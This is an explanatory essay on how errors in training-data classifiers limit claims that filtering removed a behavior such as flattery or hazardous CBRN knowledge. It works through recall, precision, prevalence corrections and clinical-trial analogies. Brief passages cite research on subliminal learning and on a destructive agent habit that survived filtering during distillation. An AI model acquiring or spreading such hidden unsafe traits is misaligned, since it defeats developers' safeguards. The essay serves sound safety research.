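# How errors in training-data filters limit claims about removing a behavior from a model

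## How a filtering experiment works and where its classifier can err

Data filtering means deleting selected examples from a machine-learning model's training data. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict a very large body of text, mostly from the web (pretraining). They later train on a smaller set of example conversations that show how an assistant should answer (supervised fine-tuning). Developers filter both kinds of data, sometimes only to get cleaner text and sometimes as a safety measure. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, call pretraining filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download.

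Researchers also use filtering as an experiment. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users, and its developers suspect it learned this from flattering replies in the training data. They can delete those replies, train the model again and see whether the flattery goes away. They would like to conclude from the result either that the flattering replies caused the behavior or that the cause lies elsewhere, but both conclusions assume that the deletion worked. With a million examples to sort, the developers use a classifier, a program that assigns each example to a category and gets some of them wrong.

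A *trait* is a property of training examples, such as flattery in a reply, and a *behavior* is what the trained model does when someone tests it. The experiment tests whether a trait in the training data produces a behavior in the model.

### The steps of the experiment

The researcher first chooses a trait and the behavior it might cause, then writes a rubric, which is a set of instructions defining what counts as an instance of the trait. Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* gives a rubric for a chatbot's habit of telling distressed users "your feelings are valid." A reply that prominently uses that phrase scores +5, one that validates the user without the word "valid" scores +3, neutral emotional engagement scores 0, and a purely factual reply scores −5.

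Next, a classifier gives every example a score. The classifier may be a list of forbidden words, a small network trained on labeled examples, or a large language model with the rubric in its prompt. The choice often depends on cost. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) got their best test scores from a large model, but running it over a whole pretraining corpus was too expensive, so they used a much smaller one for the scan. In *Deep Ignorance*, one of the filters that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built applies a keyword list first, and over 90% of documents never reach its classifier. A relevant document that avoids the listed words therefore stays in the data, however good the classifier is.

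The researcher then deletes the examples that score above a threshold, and the rest form the *retained set*. Some researchers fix the score at which deletion starts; Rosser and Lee fixed the share, deleting the top-scoring 10% of documents and, in a second pass, the top 25%. With a fixed share, if 1% of the examples have the trait and the researcher deletes 10%, at least nine in ten deletions are mistakes, even with a perfect ranking. Researchers can also delete less than a whole document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove single tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and leave the rest of the document in place. The classifier, rubric and threshold together make up the *filter*.

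Retraining should start from the same point and use the same settings as before, so that only the data differ. Deletion also makes the dataset smaller, and experiments handle this in different ways. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) replaced the deleted examples with repeats from the retained set. Other researchers train on the smaller dataset.

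Finally, the researcher gives the same test questions to the retrained model and to a baseline model trained on the unfiltered data. An *outcome judge*, usually another language model, scores the answers. A model might lose a behavior just because it had less training data, so a careful design adds a *random-removal control*, a model retrained on data with the same number of examples removed at random. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) includes a control of this sort that drops half the data.

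Results also vary with the random seed used in each training run. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), one model's score for destructive actions rose from 8.8% to 27.8% when one of 1,200 examples was deleted. That example is unlikely to have caused the increase, which the paper interprets as a sign of how much results vary between seeds. A comparison with only one training run per condition is therefore weak evidence.

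### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Any example either has the trait or lacks it, and the filter either removes it or leaves it in. That gives four outcomes. A *true positive* has the trait and goes. A *true negative* lacks it and stays. A *false negative* has the trait but stays in the training data, and a *false positive* lacks the trait but goes anyway. ("Positive" comes from medical testing and means only that the test flagged something.)

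Filters that use word lists can easily make both errors. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes a filter for text that mentions particular animals. The list misses a passage that describes a cat without naming it. A cruder filter that searched for the letters "cat" anywhere would also remove text containing "category" or "scatter".

A classifier's decision counts as an error when it disagrees with a *reference label*, another judgment of the same document that may itself be wrong. Medical researchers used to call such a reference a "gold standard", but Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, explains that many now prefer "reference standard" because these references have their own problems of validity. In filtering work, the reference label often comes from another model. Rosser and Lee, for example, tuned their classifier's prompt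 on 100 documents, using Claude Opus 4.6's judgments as the "ground truth".

Given reference labels, four rates follow from the counts:

- *Recall*, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of examples with the trait that the filter removes: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).
- *Specificity* is the share of examples without the trait that the filter leaves in: true negatives / (true negatives + false positives).
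- *Precision* is the share of removed examples that have the trait: true positives / (true positives + false positives).
- *Prevalence* is the share of a dataset that has the trait, whatever the filter does.

Suppose a training set has 1,000,000 examples, 1% of them flattering, and a filter has 90% recall and 98% specificity. The filter removes 90% of the 10,000 flattering examples and wrongly removes 2% of the 990,000 others.

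| | Removed | Left in | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the trait | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Lacks the trait | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

The filter's precision is 9,000 / 28,800, or 31%, so more than two thirds of the examples it deleted were not flattery. The 1,000 flattering examples that remain make up about 0.1% of the retained set, so filtering cut the prevalence of flattery roughly tenfold but did not eliminate it. The filter classifies 97.9% of examples correctly, which is less than the 99% it would get by deleting nothing.

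People mix up recall and precision constantly. Trevethan traces the mistake to a fallacy, "confusion of the inverse": a dog very likely has four legs, but a four-legged animal is not very likely to be a dog. Here the filter catches 90% of the flattery, and it does not follow that 90% of its catch is flattery. What connects the two numbers is prevalence, through a formula that Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give for medical tests:

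precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With the numbers above this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198), or 31% again. The share of the retained set that still has the trait has a similar form:

remaining prevalence = ((1 − recall) × prevalence) / ((1 − recall) × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence))

which gives 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.9702), about 0.1%. If recall and specificity stay put and 10% of the data are flattering, precision rises to 83%. If only 0.1% are, it falls to 4%.

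Filtering studies often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Like precision, F1 depends on how common the target material is. The filter in the example has an F1 of 0.94 on a test set that is half flattery, but 0.46 on the actual training data. Chen and colleagues report an F1 of 0.94 for the classifier they went on to use, measured on synthetic documents that language models wrote for the test. To calculate how much their filter missed or wrongly deleted in real web text, a reader would also need to know its recall and specificity on that text and how common the harmful material was.

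Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it miss fewer target examples but wrongly flag more of the others. Monaghan and colleagues give the example of a blood measure that doctors use to decide which men need a biopsy for prostate cancer. At a cutoff of 0.08, the measure had 98% sensitivity and 16% specificity. Lowering the cutoff to 0.05 raised sensitivity to 99.6% and cut specificity to 3%, while raising it to 0.15 gave 72% sensitivity and 57% specificity. The same tradeoff applies to a data filter. Suppose a lower threshold in the running example brought recall to 99% and specificity to 90%. Only 100 flattering examples would remain, but wrong removals would rise from 19,800 to 99,000, or 88 more wrong removals for each additional flattering example caught. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately over-filtered to keep false negatives down. That seems reasonable for keeping dangerous knowledge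 out of a model, but it is less obviously right for finding out what caused a behavior, because each wrong removal is an unintended change to the data.

Recall and specificity also depend on the examples used to measure them. Monaghan and colleagues treat the two as stable for practical purposes when prevalence changes, but Trevethan warns against regarding them as fixed attributes of a test. That caution seems justified for training data. A filter tested only on gushing praise will probably do worse on faint praise, which may be most of the praise in a real dataset.

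### The filter effect and the trait-removal effect

The experiment described so far measures the *filter effect*, which is the change in behavior from applying this filter and retraining. Researchers usually want to make a claim about the *trait-removal effect*, which is the change that would follow from removing every example with the trait and nothing else. The subject here is the difference between these two effects.

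Some notation makes the gap exact. Write B(X) for the behavior of a model trained on dataset X, averaged over training runs. Let D be the full dataset, R the retained set and P the dataset that a perfect filter would leave. Then

filter effect = B(R) − B(D)

trait-removal effect = B(P) − B(D)

and the difference between them is B(R) − B(P). In the running example P has 990,000 examples. R has the same ones, minus the 19,800 false positives, plus the 1,000 false negatives. Nobody has trained a model on P, since anyone able to assemble P would have had no need of the filter.

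The filter effect can be smaller or larger than the effect of removing all the flattery and nothing else. Suppose the baseline model flatters in 40% of test conversations and the retrained one in 30%, a filter effect of −10 percentage points. If the 1,000 remaining examples are enough to sustain most of the behavior, complete removal might have brought the rate close to zero. But the 19,800 wrong removals may have included many warm, encouraging and honest replies, and their loss alone could have made the model curt. In that case, removing only the flattery might have lowered the rate by just a few points. Experiments that vary the filter's quality could help distinguish these cases, which have the same filter effect, but not every study runs them. *DETER* (2026), which filters medical text and also trains a model against it, leaves sensitivity to classifier errors an open question.

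Rubric ambiguity differs from false negatives and false positives because it changes which examples count as errors. P is only well defined if "flattering" is. Suppose a second careful reader applies the same rubric and counts another 5,000 examples as flattery, all mild compliments that the filter left in. Recall is now 9,000 out of 15,000, or 60%, and the retained set holds 6,000 flattering examples where the first reader found 1,000, although neither the filter nor the retrained model has changed. Rosser and Lee's prompt shows how such doubts can arise in practice. The rubric is about validating feelings, but the surrounding instructions tell the classifier to look for *indirect* influence on that behavior, such as deference to authority or a reluctance to disagree. A high score could reflect either one.

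The gap matters most when filtering fails to change the behavior. For most of the behaviors that Rosser and Lee studied, deleting the top-scoring documents did little more than deleting documents at random. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, discuss seven hypotheses for why filters fail in this way. One is that very mild examples of the trait slipped past the filter, in which case the trait-removal effect could still be large. Another is subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data with no semantic connection to it, in which case even a perfect filter would achieve little. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) gives the example of a preference for certain animals that passes from one model to another through sequences of numbers. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier to detect medical knowledge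 as a proxy for whatever text makes a model better at medicine, and they similarly note that some influential text may contain no medical knowledge.

Researchers can interpret a filter's effect in three ways. Some consider the filter as applied to be what the experiment tests, so they would name the classifier, rubric and threshold and limit their claims to that setup. Others treat classifier error as a measurement problem that statistics can correct. They would estimate recall and specificity on a sample with reference labels, then calculate what complete removal would have done. A third group is skeptical of both approaches because they doubt that the behavior comes from examples a classifier could flag. They can cite *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, in which a second, model-based filter found only one more example to delete among 1,200 and the destructive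 habit still passed to the new model.

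## The view that the filter as applied is the thing being tested

A company that plans to filter a trait out of its training data with a particular classifier and threshold needs to know how that filter, including its mistakes, affects the model. It can find out by training one model with the filter and one without. On this view, the effect of a perfect filter is irrelevant because no perfect filter is available.

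The comparison also needs few assumptions. Both models exist, so anyone with access can test them. If they share an architecture, training settings and amount of data, then any difference between them beyond the usual variation between training runs comes from what the filter did to the data. The comparison also doesn't require anyone to decide which training examples truly had the trait. In the flattery example above, the two readers disagree about how much flattery the filter missed, but how often the retrained model flatters doesn't depend on which of them is right. The outcome judge still needs a definition of flattery to score the model's answers, but doesn't have to apply it to a million training examples.

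### The parallel with clinical trials

Clinical trials have a similar problem, because patients do not always take the treatment they are assigned. Researchers usually handle this with *intention-to-treat* analysis, which counts every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever treatment they went on to take. Ferreira and Tanni (2026), in *Why intention-to-treat matters*, explain the reasoning with a trial of two kinds of breathing support for acute respiratory failure, in which 117 of 1,766 patients switched from their assigned treatment to a different one. Patients often switch because they are getting worse or cannot tolerate the treatment, so moving the switchers to the other group, or dropping them, would leave groups that differ in how sick the patients are. Keeping everyone in their assigned group avoids this, and the result then describes what happens when doctors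 prescribe the treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for drug companies, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), treats this as the effect of a "treatment policy" that includes stopping and switching.

A filter that misses some flattery in an experiment will presumably miss about as much when the developer runs it on similar data, which is a good reason to include the effect of those misses in the estimate. Clinical trials can include patients who don't take their prescribed pills for the same reason, since patients outside the trial will skip pills too.

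The parallel with clinical trials is looser for false positives. Wrongly removing an honest, encouraging reply is more like a side effect of the treatment. Trials also have hundreds of patients in each group, while a filtering experiment may have only one model per dataset. Researchers control the data directly, so they don't need randomization to make the datasets comparable, but they do need repeated training runs to average out chance differences between runs.

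Medical researchers generally do not regard the intention-to-treat result as the effect of taking the drug. According to *Intention-to-treat. What is the question?*, intention-to-treat analysis cannot settle how treatments compare among people who follow them. In *Non-adherence in randomised controlled trials*, Mostazir, Buckman and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between the intention-to-treat result and the effect of following the treatment in seven trials of depression treatments, where on average 73% of patients in the treatment groups adhered. In one trial of cognitive behavioural therapy, 62% adhered. Being in the therapy group lowered scores on a depression questionnaire by 5.7 points, but the estimated effect among patients who would follow the therapy if offered it was 8.5 points. A health service deciding whether to offer the therapy would want the 5.7-point figure, though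 a patient determined to attend every session would probably want the 8.5-point one.

### Anthropic's 2025 experiment

Chen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, judged their filters in this way. They wanted a model that knew less about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the trait was harmful information on these subjects and the behavior was answering questions about them correctly. They tried six classification methods:

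- a small language model that they fine-tuned on examples of harmful and harmless text;
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with a prompt containing a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is harmful (they also tried a second constitution with a different focus);
- a comparison of two models' predictions, which flags a document if a model fine-tuned on harmful text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does;
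- the same comparison, with the specialized model given harmful documents in its prompt instead of extra training;
- fastText, a very cheap classifier that looks at words and pairs of words without regard to their order in the document;
- a search for the names of items on a list of dangerous entities, scored by how densely they appear.

The researchers had no labeled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version without the usual refusals wrote harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The researchers then compared the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when a classifier makes no mistakes. They left out the name search because it was meant to catch only some kinds of harm.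 The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. The researchers also read some of the documents flagged as harmful and found that they matched what they wanted to remove. This is some evidence of good precision, but reading flagged documents cannot show how many harmful ones the filter missed.

Next they trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of examples, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. The filter they chose used the small fine-tuned classifier alone. It lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a reported error of ±0.4 points. Guessing would score 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8 points above it. The drop of 2.9 points is a third of 8.7, which is the 33% relative reduction that Anthropic reported. As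 a share of raw accuracy, the drop is about 9%. If the ±0.4 figures are independent standard errors, the 33% is uncertain by five or six points either way, and the drop is very unlikely to be noise in the test. Differences between training runs could add to the uncertainty. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly.

The team compared three filters at various thresholds and picked one after seeing the results. Choosing the best filter and measuring its effect on the same test tends to exaggerate that effect. The exaggeration is probably modest here because the drop is large compared with the error, but a fresh set of questions would have settled the matter. If the threshold is part of what is being tested, it should be fixed before the final measurement.

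Surprisingly, a two-step filter that combined the fine-tuned classifier with the prompted classifier, which had the best F1, slightly raised the model's hazardous knowledge instead of reducing it. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones in their test. They also suspect that harm is too nuanced to define easily in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from labeled examples.

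How the second step works may also matter. Because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is expensive to run, it presumably rechecked only the documents that the first classifier had flagged. If so, it could only put flagged documents back into the training data, and putting too many back would explain why the model learned as much as before. It would not explain a slight rise in the relative score, but that could easily be noise, since a difference of half a percentage point in accuracy changes that score by about 6%.

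This is good evidence for judging a filter by the model it produces. On F1 alone, the prompted classifier looked like the one to add if cost allowed, but retraining showed that adding it made the filter worse. A published F1 of 0.96 therefore does not guarantee any useful effect on a model. The prompted classifier might still have worked by itself, because nobody trained a model on data filtered only by it.

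Similar mismatches appear in work on filtering for quality, where the aim is a more capable model. For *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on selecting pretraining data, 16 AI graduate students and professors labeled about 500 documents. The researchers then measured how well various filters agreed with these labels, using ROC-AUC, the chance that a filter ranks a random good document above a random bad one. AskLLM, a filter that prompts a language model to judge documents, had the highest agreement, at about 82%. But the model trained on its selection scored about 28.5% on a set of benchmark tasks, while several fastText filters with about 73% agreement produced models that scored over 31%. *Data Filtering Networks* (2023) reports a related result for images, where a model's classification accuracy did not correlate with the quality of the training set it selected.

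Rathi and Radford, by contrast, found that better classifiers of medical text were also better filters. They set each of six classifiers to remove exactly 20% of tokens and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on what remained. The result is probably due in part to their test documents coming from the same collection of educational web text as their training data. A classifier's accuracy can therefore predict its value as a filter, but finding out whether it does in a given case requires retraining.

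### Whether errors can only hide an effect

A stronger version of this view treats the measured filter effect as a minimum. The assumption is that some harmful documents surely slipped past Anthropic's filter, so removing all of them would have lowered the score by more than 2.9 points. On this argument, classifier errors can make an estimate too small but never too large, and a positive result holds however bad the filter was.

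Epidemiologists have a similar rule of thumb for studies that misjudge who was exposed to a hazard. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* describes such errors as often "non-differential", or unrelated to who gets ill, and errors of this kind pull the estimated risk toward zero on average. Rathi and Radford's experiments fit the pattern. When they flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, filtering became much less effective, with a noticeable drop even for small increases in the error rate. But random flips are the most favorable case for the rule, since they are unrelated to what a passage contains.

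For a real filter, the claim depends on several assumptions, including that the wrongly removed examples had no influence on the behavior. If Anthropic's filter also removed legitimate chemistry that helps with WMDP questions, part of the 2.9 points came from losing that chemistry, and a perfect filter might have had a smaller effect. The researchers tested the model on ordinary chemistry and biology questions and found no significant drop at their chosen threshold. This is reassuring, but a general science test could miss a narrower loss. False positives can do more damage when a method does more than delete text. *DETER* also trains the model against some of the removed text, so the model can learn to do badly on a wrongly flagged document.

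The effect of an incomplete filter is a minimum for the effect of a more thorough one only if removing more of the trait also never reverses the change in behavior. This condition may not hold. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work in which pretraining on less toxic text made models less toxic but also harder to align on toxic queries. A researcher who measured behavior only after later safety training might therefore find that a more thorough filter gave a worse result.

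This view also assumes that the outcome judge's errors are not linked to the filter's. *Challenges and pitfalls* lists an exception to the epidemiologists' rule for studies in which people report both their exposure and their illness on the same questionnaire, which links the two sets of errors. Filtering experiments can have the same problem when one language model, with the same rubric, both selects the training data and scores the retrained model. Suppose the shared model misses faint praise. The filter leaves faint praise in the data, the retrained model offers faint praise instead of gushing, and the judge counts this as no flattery. The filter effect then looks larger than the true change in flattery.

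Even if all of this holds, the rule describes an average over training runs, and a single run can fall above or below that average. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* qualifies the epidemiological version of the rule too, noting that errors in measuring exposure and outcome often make a real effect look smaller, even when the errors are independent, but don't always do so.

In some studies the same errors inflate the estimate. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* compares research on individuals with research on whole groups, such as towns. Misjudging who was exposed makes the towns look more alike in exposure than they are, but doesn't change the difference in illness between them, so a given amount of exposure appears to do more harm. A researcher could make this mistake by training models on several datasets, using a classifier to estimate how much flattery each contains, and calculating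 the change in behavior per percentage point of flattery. If the classifier's error rates were the same in every dataset, the datasets would look more similar than they are, and the effect of flattery would look larger than it is.

### How far the result carries

Anthropic's experiment supports the fairly specific claim that a medium-sized model scored 2.9 points lower on WMDP when the researchers removed the documents their fine-tuned classifier scored above 0.939 and replaced them with others from a larger pool. A developer with a similar corpus and model has good reason to try the same filter.

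The result does not show what a better filter would do, and the way a filter removes data can also matter. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on chess games and held back examples of how to respond to check. Deleting whole games that contained a check delayed the skill 78–87% as much as ignoring only the moves that responded to check, though both methods left the same share of those moves for training.

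Moving the same filter to another dataset changes what it removes. If the trait is much rarer there, the filter's precision falls, and the experiment may mostly test the effect of removing data without the trait.

Model size can reverse a filter's effect. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied five standard quality filters to a sample of web text containing about 670 million tokens. With models of 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered datasets beat the unfiltered text at every amount of training tested. With models of 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text beat all five after enough training. Rathi and Radford, however, found that filtering to remove medical knowledge grew more effective as models got larger.

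Later training can also undo a filter's effect. When Marosi and Antal trained models on the held-back chess moves for the first time, the models learned the skill with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3–7.5% counting a short warm-up on other moves. A low score straight after filtering is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform after further training.

A result showing that a filter had no effect needs particularly careful interpretation. The FDA warns that intention-to-treat results are generally not conservative in trials meant to show that one treatment is no worse than another, because patients who stop or switch treatments make the groups look more alike. In simulations from *Statistical considerations in the design and analysis of non-inferiority trials*, intention-to-treat analysis wrongly passed an inferior treatment as much as 10% of the time when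 90% of patients adhered. A developer who filters out flattery and sees no change has learned that this filter is not worth using on this model, but has learned much less about whether flattery in the data matters.

A clear effect from filtering also doesn't show which trait of the text caused it. Many developers select pretraining text with a classifier that scores how closely each document resembles a high-quality collection, and the resulting models do better on benchmarks. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes these gains mainly to the removal of bad text, rather than to the remaining text's resemblance to the collection. It describes cases in which the filtered data produced a better model than the high-quality collection itself.

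## The view that measured error rates can be corrected for

A researcher who wants to know whether flattering examples teach a model to flatter needs more than the filter effect, which depends on the classifier's accuracy. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they correct for the test's measured error rates. Someone studying a training-data filter can likewise use reference labels for a sample of training examples to measure the classifier's error rates, then correct the filter effect to estimate the trait-removal effect.

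The correction first estimates how much of the trait was in the data and how much the filter left there. This is fairly standard statistics and mostly requires enough labels. The second step, inferring the model's behavior from those estimates, also requires assumptions about how models learn, which can't be tested by labeling data.

### Estimating how common the trait is

The filter in the running example flags 2.88% of the million training examples, although only 1% are flattery. The flagged share combines the flattering examples that the filter catches with the others that it flags by mistake:

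flagged share = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

A researcher who knows the flagged share, the recall and the specificity can solve this for the prevalence:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Here it gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88, or 1%, which is correct. The numerator subtracts the 2% of examples that this filter would flag in a dataset with no flattery. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the filter's chance of flagging a flattering example minus its chance of flagging any other example. If a filter flags at random, J is zero and the formula has no answer, because the flagged share would be the same at any prevalence.

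For a rare trait, the prevalence estimate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity is 97.5% instead of 98%, the same flagged share implies that the prevalence of flattery is 0.43%, less than half the original estimate of 1%. At 97%, the estimate is −0.14%, which is impossible. Recall matters much less. Changing it from 90% to 80% only moves the estimate from 1% to 1.13%.

Impossible answers are still useful. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such answers mean the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed data, perhaps because the validation sample came from a different population. In the example, a flagged share of 2.88% rules out any specificity below about 97.1%, unless the filter is worse than chance. Anyone with a published specificity and a flagged share can run this check without labeling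 any data.

### Estimating what complete removal would do

With D, R and P again standing for the full dataset, the retained set and the perfectly filtered set, let M be P with the missed examples put back, so that M differs from D only by the true positives. Then

filter effect = [B(P) − B(D)] + [B(M) − B(P)] + [B(R) − B(M)]

The terms on the right are the trait-removal effect, the contribution of the examples the filter missed, and the effect of its wrong removals. The equation holds exactly, however the model uses its data. But an ordinary experiment trains models only on D and R, so it can measure only the sum of the three terms.

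To get further, the researcher has to assume something. The simplest assumptions are that behavior is linear in prevalence, so that halving the share of flattery in the data removes half of its effect, and that the wrong removals do nothing. Then

trait-removal effect = filter effect / proportional fall in prevalence

Economists call this ratio the Wald estimator and use it when an experiment moves only some people into a treatment. In the therapy trial described earlier, dividing the 5.7-point effect of being offered therapy by the 62% who adhered gives 9.2 points, not far from the 8.5 that Mostazir and colleagues estimated for patients who would follow the therapy.

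For a filter, the proportional fall in prevalence works out as

(recall − flagged share) / (1 − flagged share)

Prevalence no longer appears in the formula. The filter scored every example, so the researcher knows the flagged share exactly, and recall is the only unknown.

Suppose filtering cuts the model's flattery from 40% of test conversations to 20%. If the filter's recall was 90%, the share of flattering examples in the data fell by 89.7%, and removing all of them should have lowered flattery by 22 points, slightly more than the 20 observed. If recall was only 50% and the filter flagged the same share of the data, the share of flattering examples fell by 48.5%, and removing all of them should have lowered flattery by 41 points. Flattery could fall by at most 40 points, so at least one assumption is wrong. Perhaps recall was above 51%, mistakenly removing other examples also reduced flattery,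 or flattery does not change linearly with the share of flattering examples.

Correcting for error rates this way relies on the strong assumption that flattery increases linearly with the number of flattering examples. If 1,000 flattering examples teach a model flattery almost as well as 10,000 do, filtering out 90% of the 10,000 will have only a small effect, and dividing that effect by 0.897 leaves it small.

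The formula also holds only if missed examples are as influential as caught ones, which is doubtful when a filter catches gushing praise and misses faint praise. Suppose recall is 50% and each missed example has half the influence of a caught one. The filter then removed about two thirds of the total influence, and the implied drop is about 30 points instead of 41. If the missed examples are more influential than the caught ones, the implied drop is larger than 41 points.

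Allowing the wrong removals to have an effect adds a term:

trait-removal effect = (filter effect − effect of wrong removals) / proportional fall in prevalence

In the earlier example, flattery dropped 20 points with a filter at 90% recall. If the filter also deleted warm but honest replies, and losing those alone would have lowered flattery by 6 points, then removing all the flattery and nothing else from the training data would have lowered it by 14 / 0.897, or about 16 points. But wrong removals can also increase flattery. A filter might delete replies that quote a gushing passage to criticize it, and those replies may have trained the model to be blunt. If losing them raised flattery by 6 points, the implied drop from complete removal is 26 / 0.897, or about 29 points.

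In this example, the uncorrected filter effect is too large whenever the wrong removals account for more than about 2 of the 20 points. They could easily account for that much, since the filter wrongly deletes two examples for every flattering one it catches. Checking whether they do takes another training run, because reference labels can identify wrong removals but don't measure what the model learns from those examples.

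### Why random errors usually shrink an effect, and when they don't

The rule of thumb that random errors only hide effects comes from the same algebra. The biostatistician Irwin Bross studied the problem in 1954. One of his examples was a large mental health survey that can't give every respondent a psychiatric diagnosis, and so sorts people by their scores on a questionnaire. If a researcher uses such a measure to compare two groups, each group's measured rate is J times its true rate, plus a constant equal to 1 − specificity. Subtracting one group from the other removes the constant:

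measured difference = J × true difference

For any measure that does better than chance, J is between 0 and 1, so on average the measured difference is no larger than the true one. A test for whether the groups differ is still valid, but it misses more real differences than it would with perfect measurement.

In a filtering experiment, this result applies most directly to the outcome judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge with 90% recall and 70% specificity, which gives a J of 0.6. With this judge, the 40% flattery rate would be measured as 54% and the 20% rate as 42%, so the 20-point drop would look like 12 points. A researcher would then need to divide the measured drop by 0.6 to correct for the judge's errors and again by 0.897 to correct for the filter's.

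The filter's errors work a little differently from errors in a health survey. A survey that lists unexposed people as exposed dilutes the exposed group, and when exposure is rare, this causes most of the bias. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, simulated studies in which exposure doubled the risk of illness and 10% of people were exposed. With perfect recall and 80% specificity, the average estimated risk ratio was only about 1.35, but with 80% recall and perfect specificity it was at least 1.9. A filter's wrong removals barely dilute its effect as long as the removed examples really are harmless. The effect is too small mainly because of the examples the filter misses.

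Correcting for dilution makes an estimate larger but not more convincing. Greenland and Gustafson (2006) make this point in *Accounting for independent nondifferential misclassification does not increase certainty*. Dividing an estimate by 0.485 also divides its margin of error by 0.485, so the estimate is no further from zero relative to that margin. This matters a lot for null results. Suppose a filter with 50% recall changes flattery by −1 point, with a 95% interval from −5 to +3. The corrected estimate is about −2 points, with an interval from −10 to +6. The result is still null, but the corrected interval shows that the experiment could have missed quite a large effect.

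Bross's result requires the measure to have the same error rates in both groups, but a judge's error rates may differ between two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw scores from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

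A model and its filtered version are probably more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so the mismatch should usually be smaller. I would not count on this for a trait like flattery, though, because the filter removes the obvious examples and may leave a model whose flattery is harder to spot.

*The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, a paper on medical screening, found that when two groups are compared, most of the bias comes from differences in their false positive rates. In *Skewed Score*, the UK AI Security Institute proposes one remedy, a statistical model that estimates the grader's biases together with the result of interest.

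Even when the error rates are equal, Bross's result describes an average over many studies. In one simulation by Jurek and colleagues, the true risk ratio was 1.5, recall and specificity were both 80%, and the average estimate was 1.28. But 19% of the simulated studies gave an estimate above 1.5, and 9% gave one below 1, which made exposure look protective. When the illness was ten times as common, almost no study overestimated the risk, because there was less random noise to outweigh the bias. A filtering experiment with one training run per dataset may well be closer to the first, noisier case.

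Researchers tend to report the effects that reach statistical significance. In *Reflection on modern methods*, van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) warn that when estimates are imprecise, selecting the significant ones is likely to leave substantial overestimates. They also note that dividing a continuous measurement into categories can make its errors depend on the outcome, even if the original errors did not. Filters divide measurements this way whenever they apply a threshold to a trait that comes in degrees.

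Classifier errors inflate the effect by a factor of 1 / J in the comparisons between whole datasets described earlier. Brenner, Savitz and colleagues (1992) found in *Effects of Nondifferential Exposure Misclassification in Ecologic Studies* that this kind of overestimate can be extreme. The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects it if the error rates are known and the same in every dataset.

### How uncertain the corrected figures are

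Researchers have to estimate recall and specificity from a validation sample, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected figure. For the Rogan-Gladen estimator, the variance is approximately

[F(1 − F)/N + recall(1 − recall) × prevalence²/m₁ + specificity(1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)²/m₀] / J²

where F is the flagged share, N is the number of examples the filter scored, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labeled examples with and without the trait. Scoring more examples shrinks only the first term. Dividing by J² means that a poor classifier magnifies all of them.

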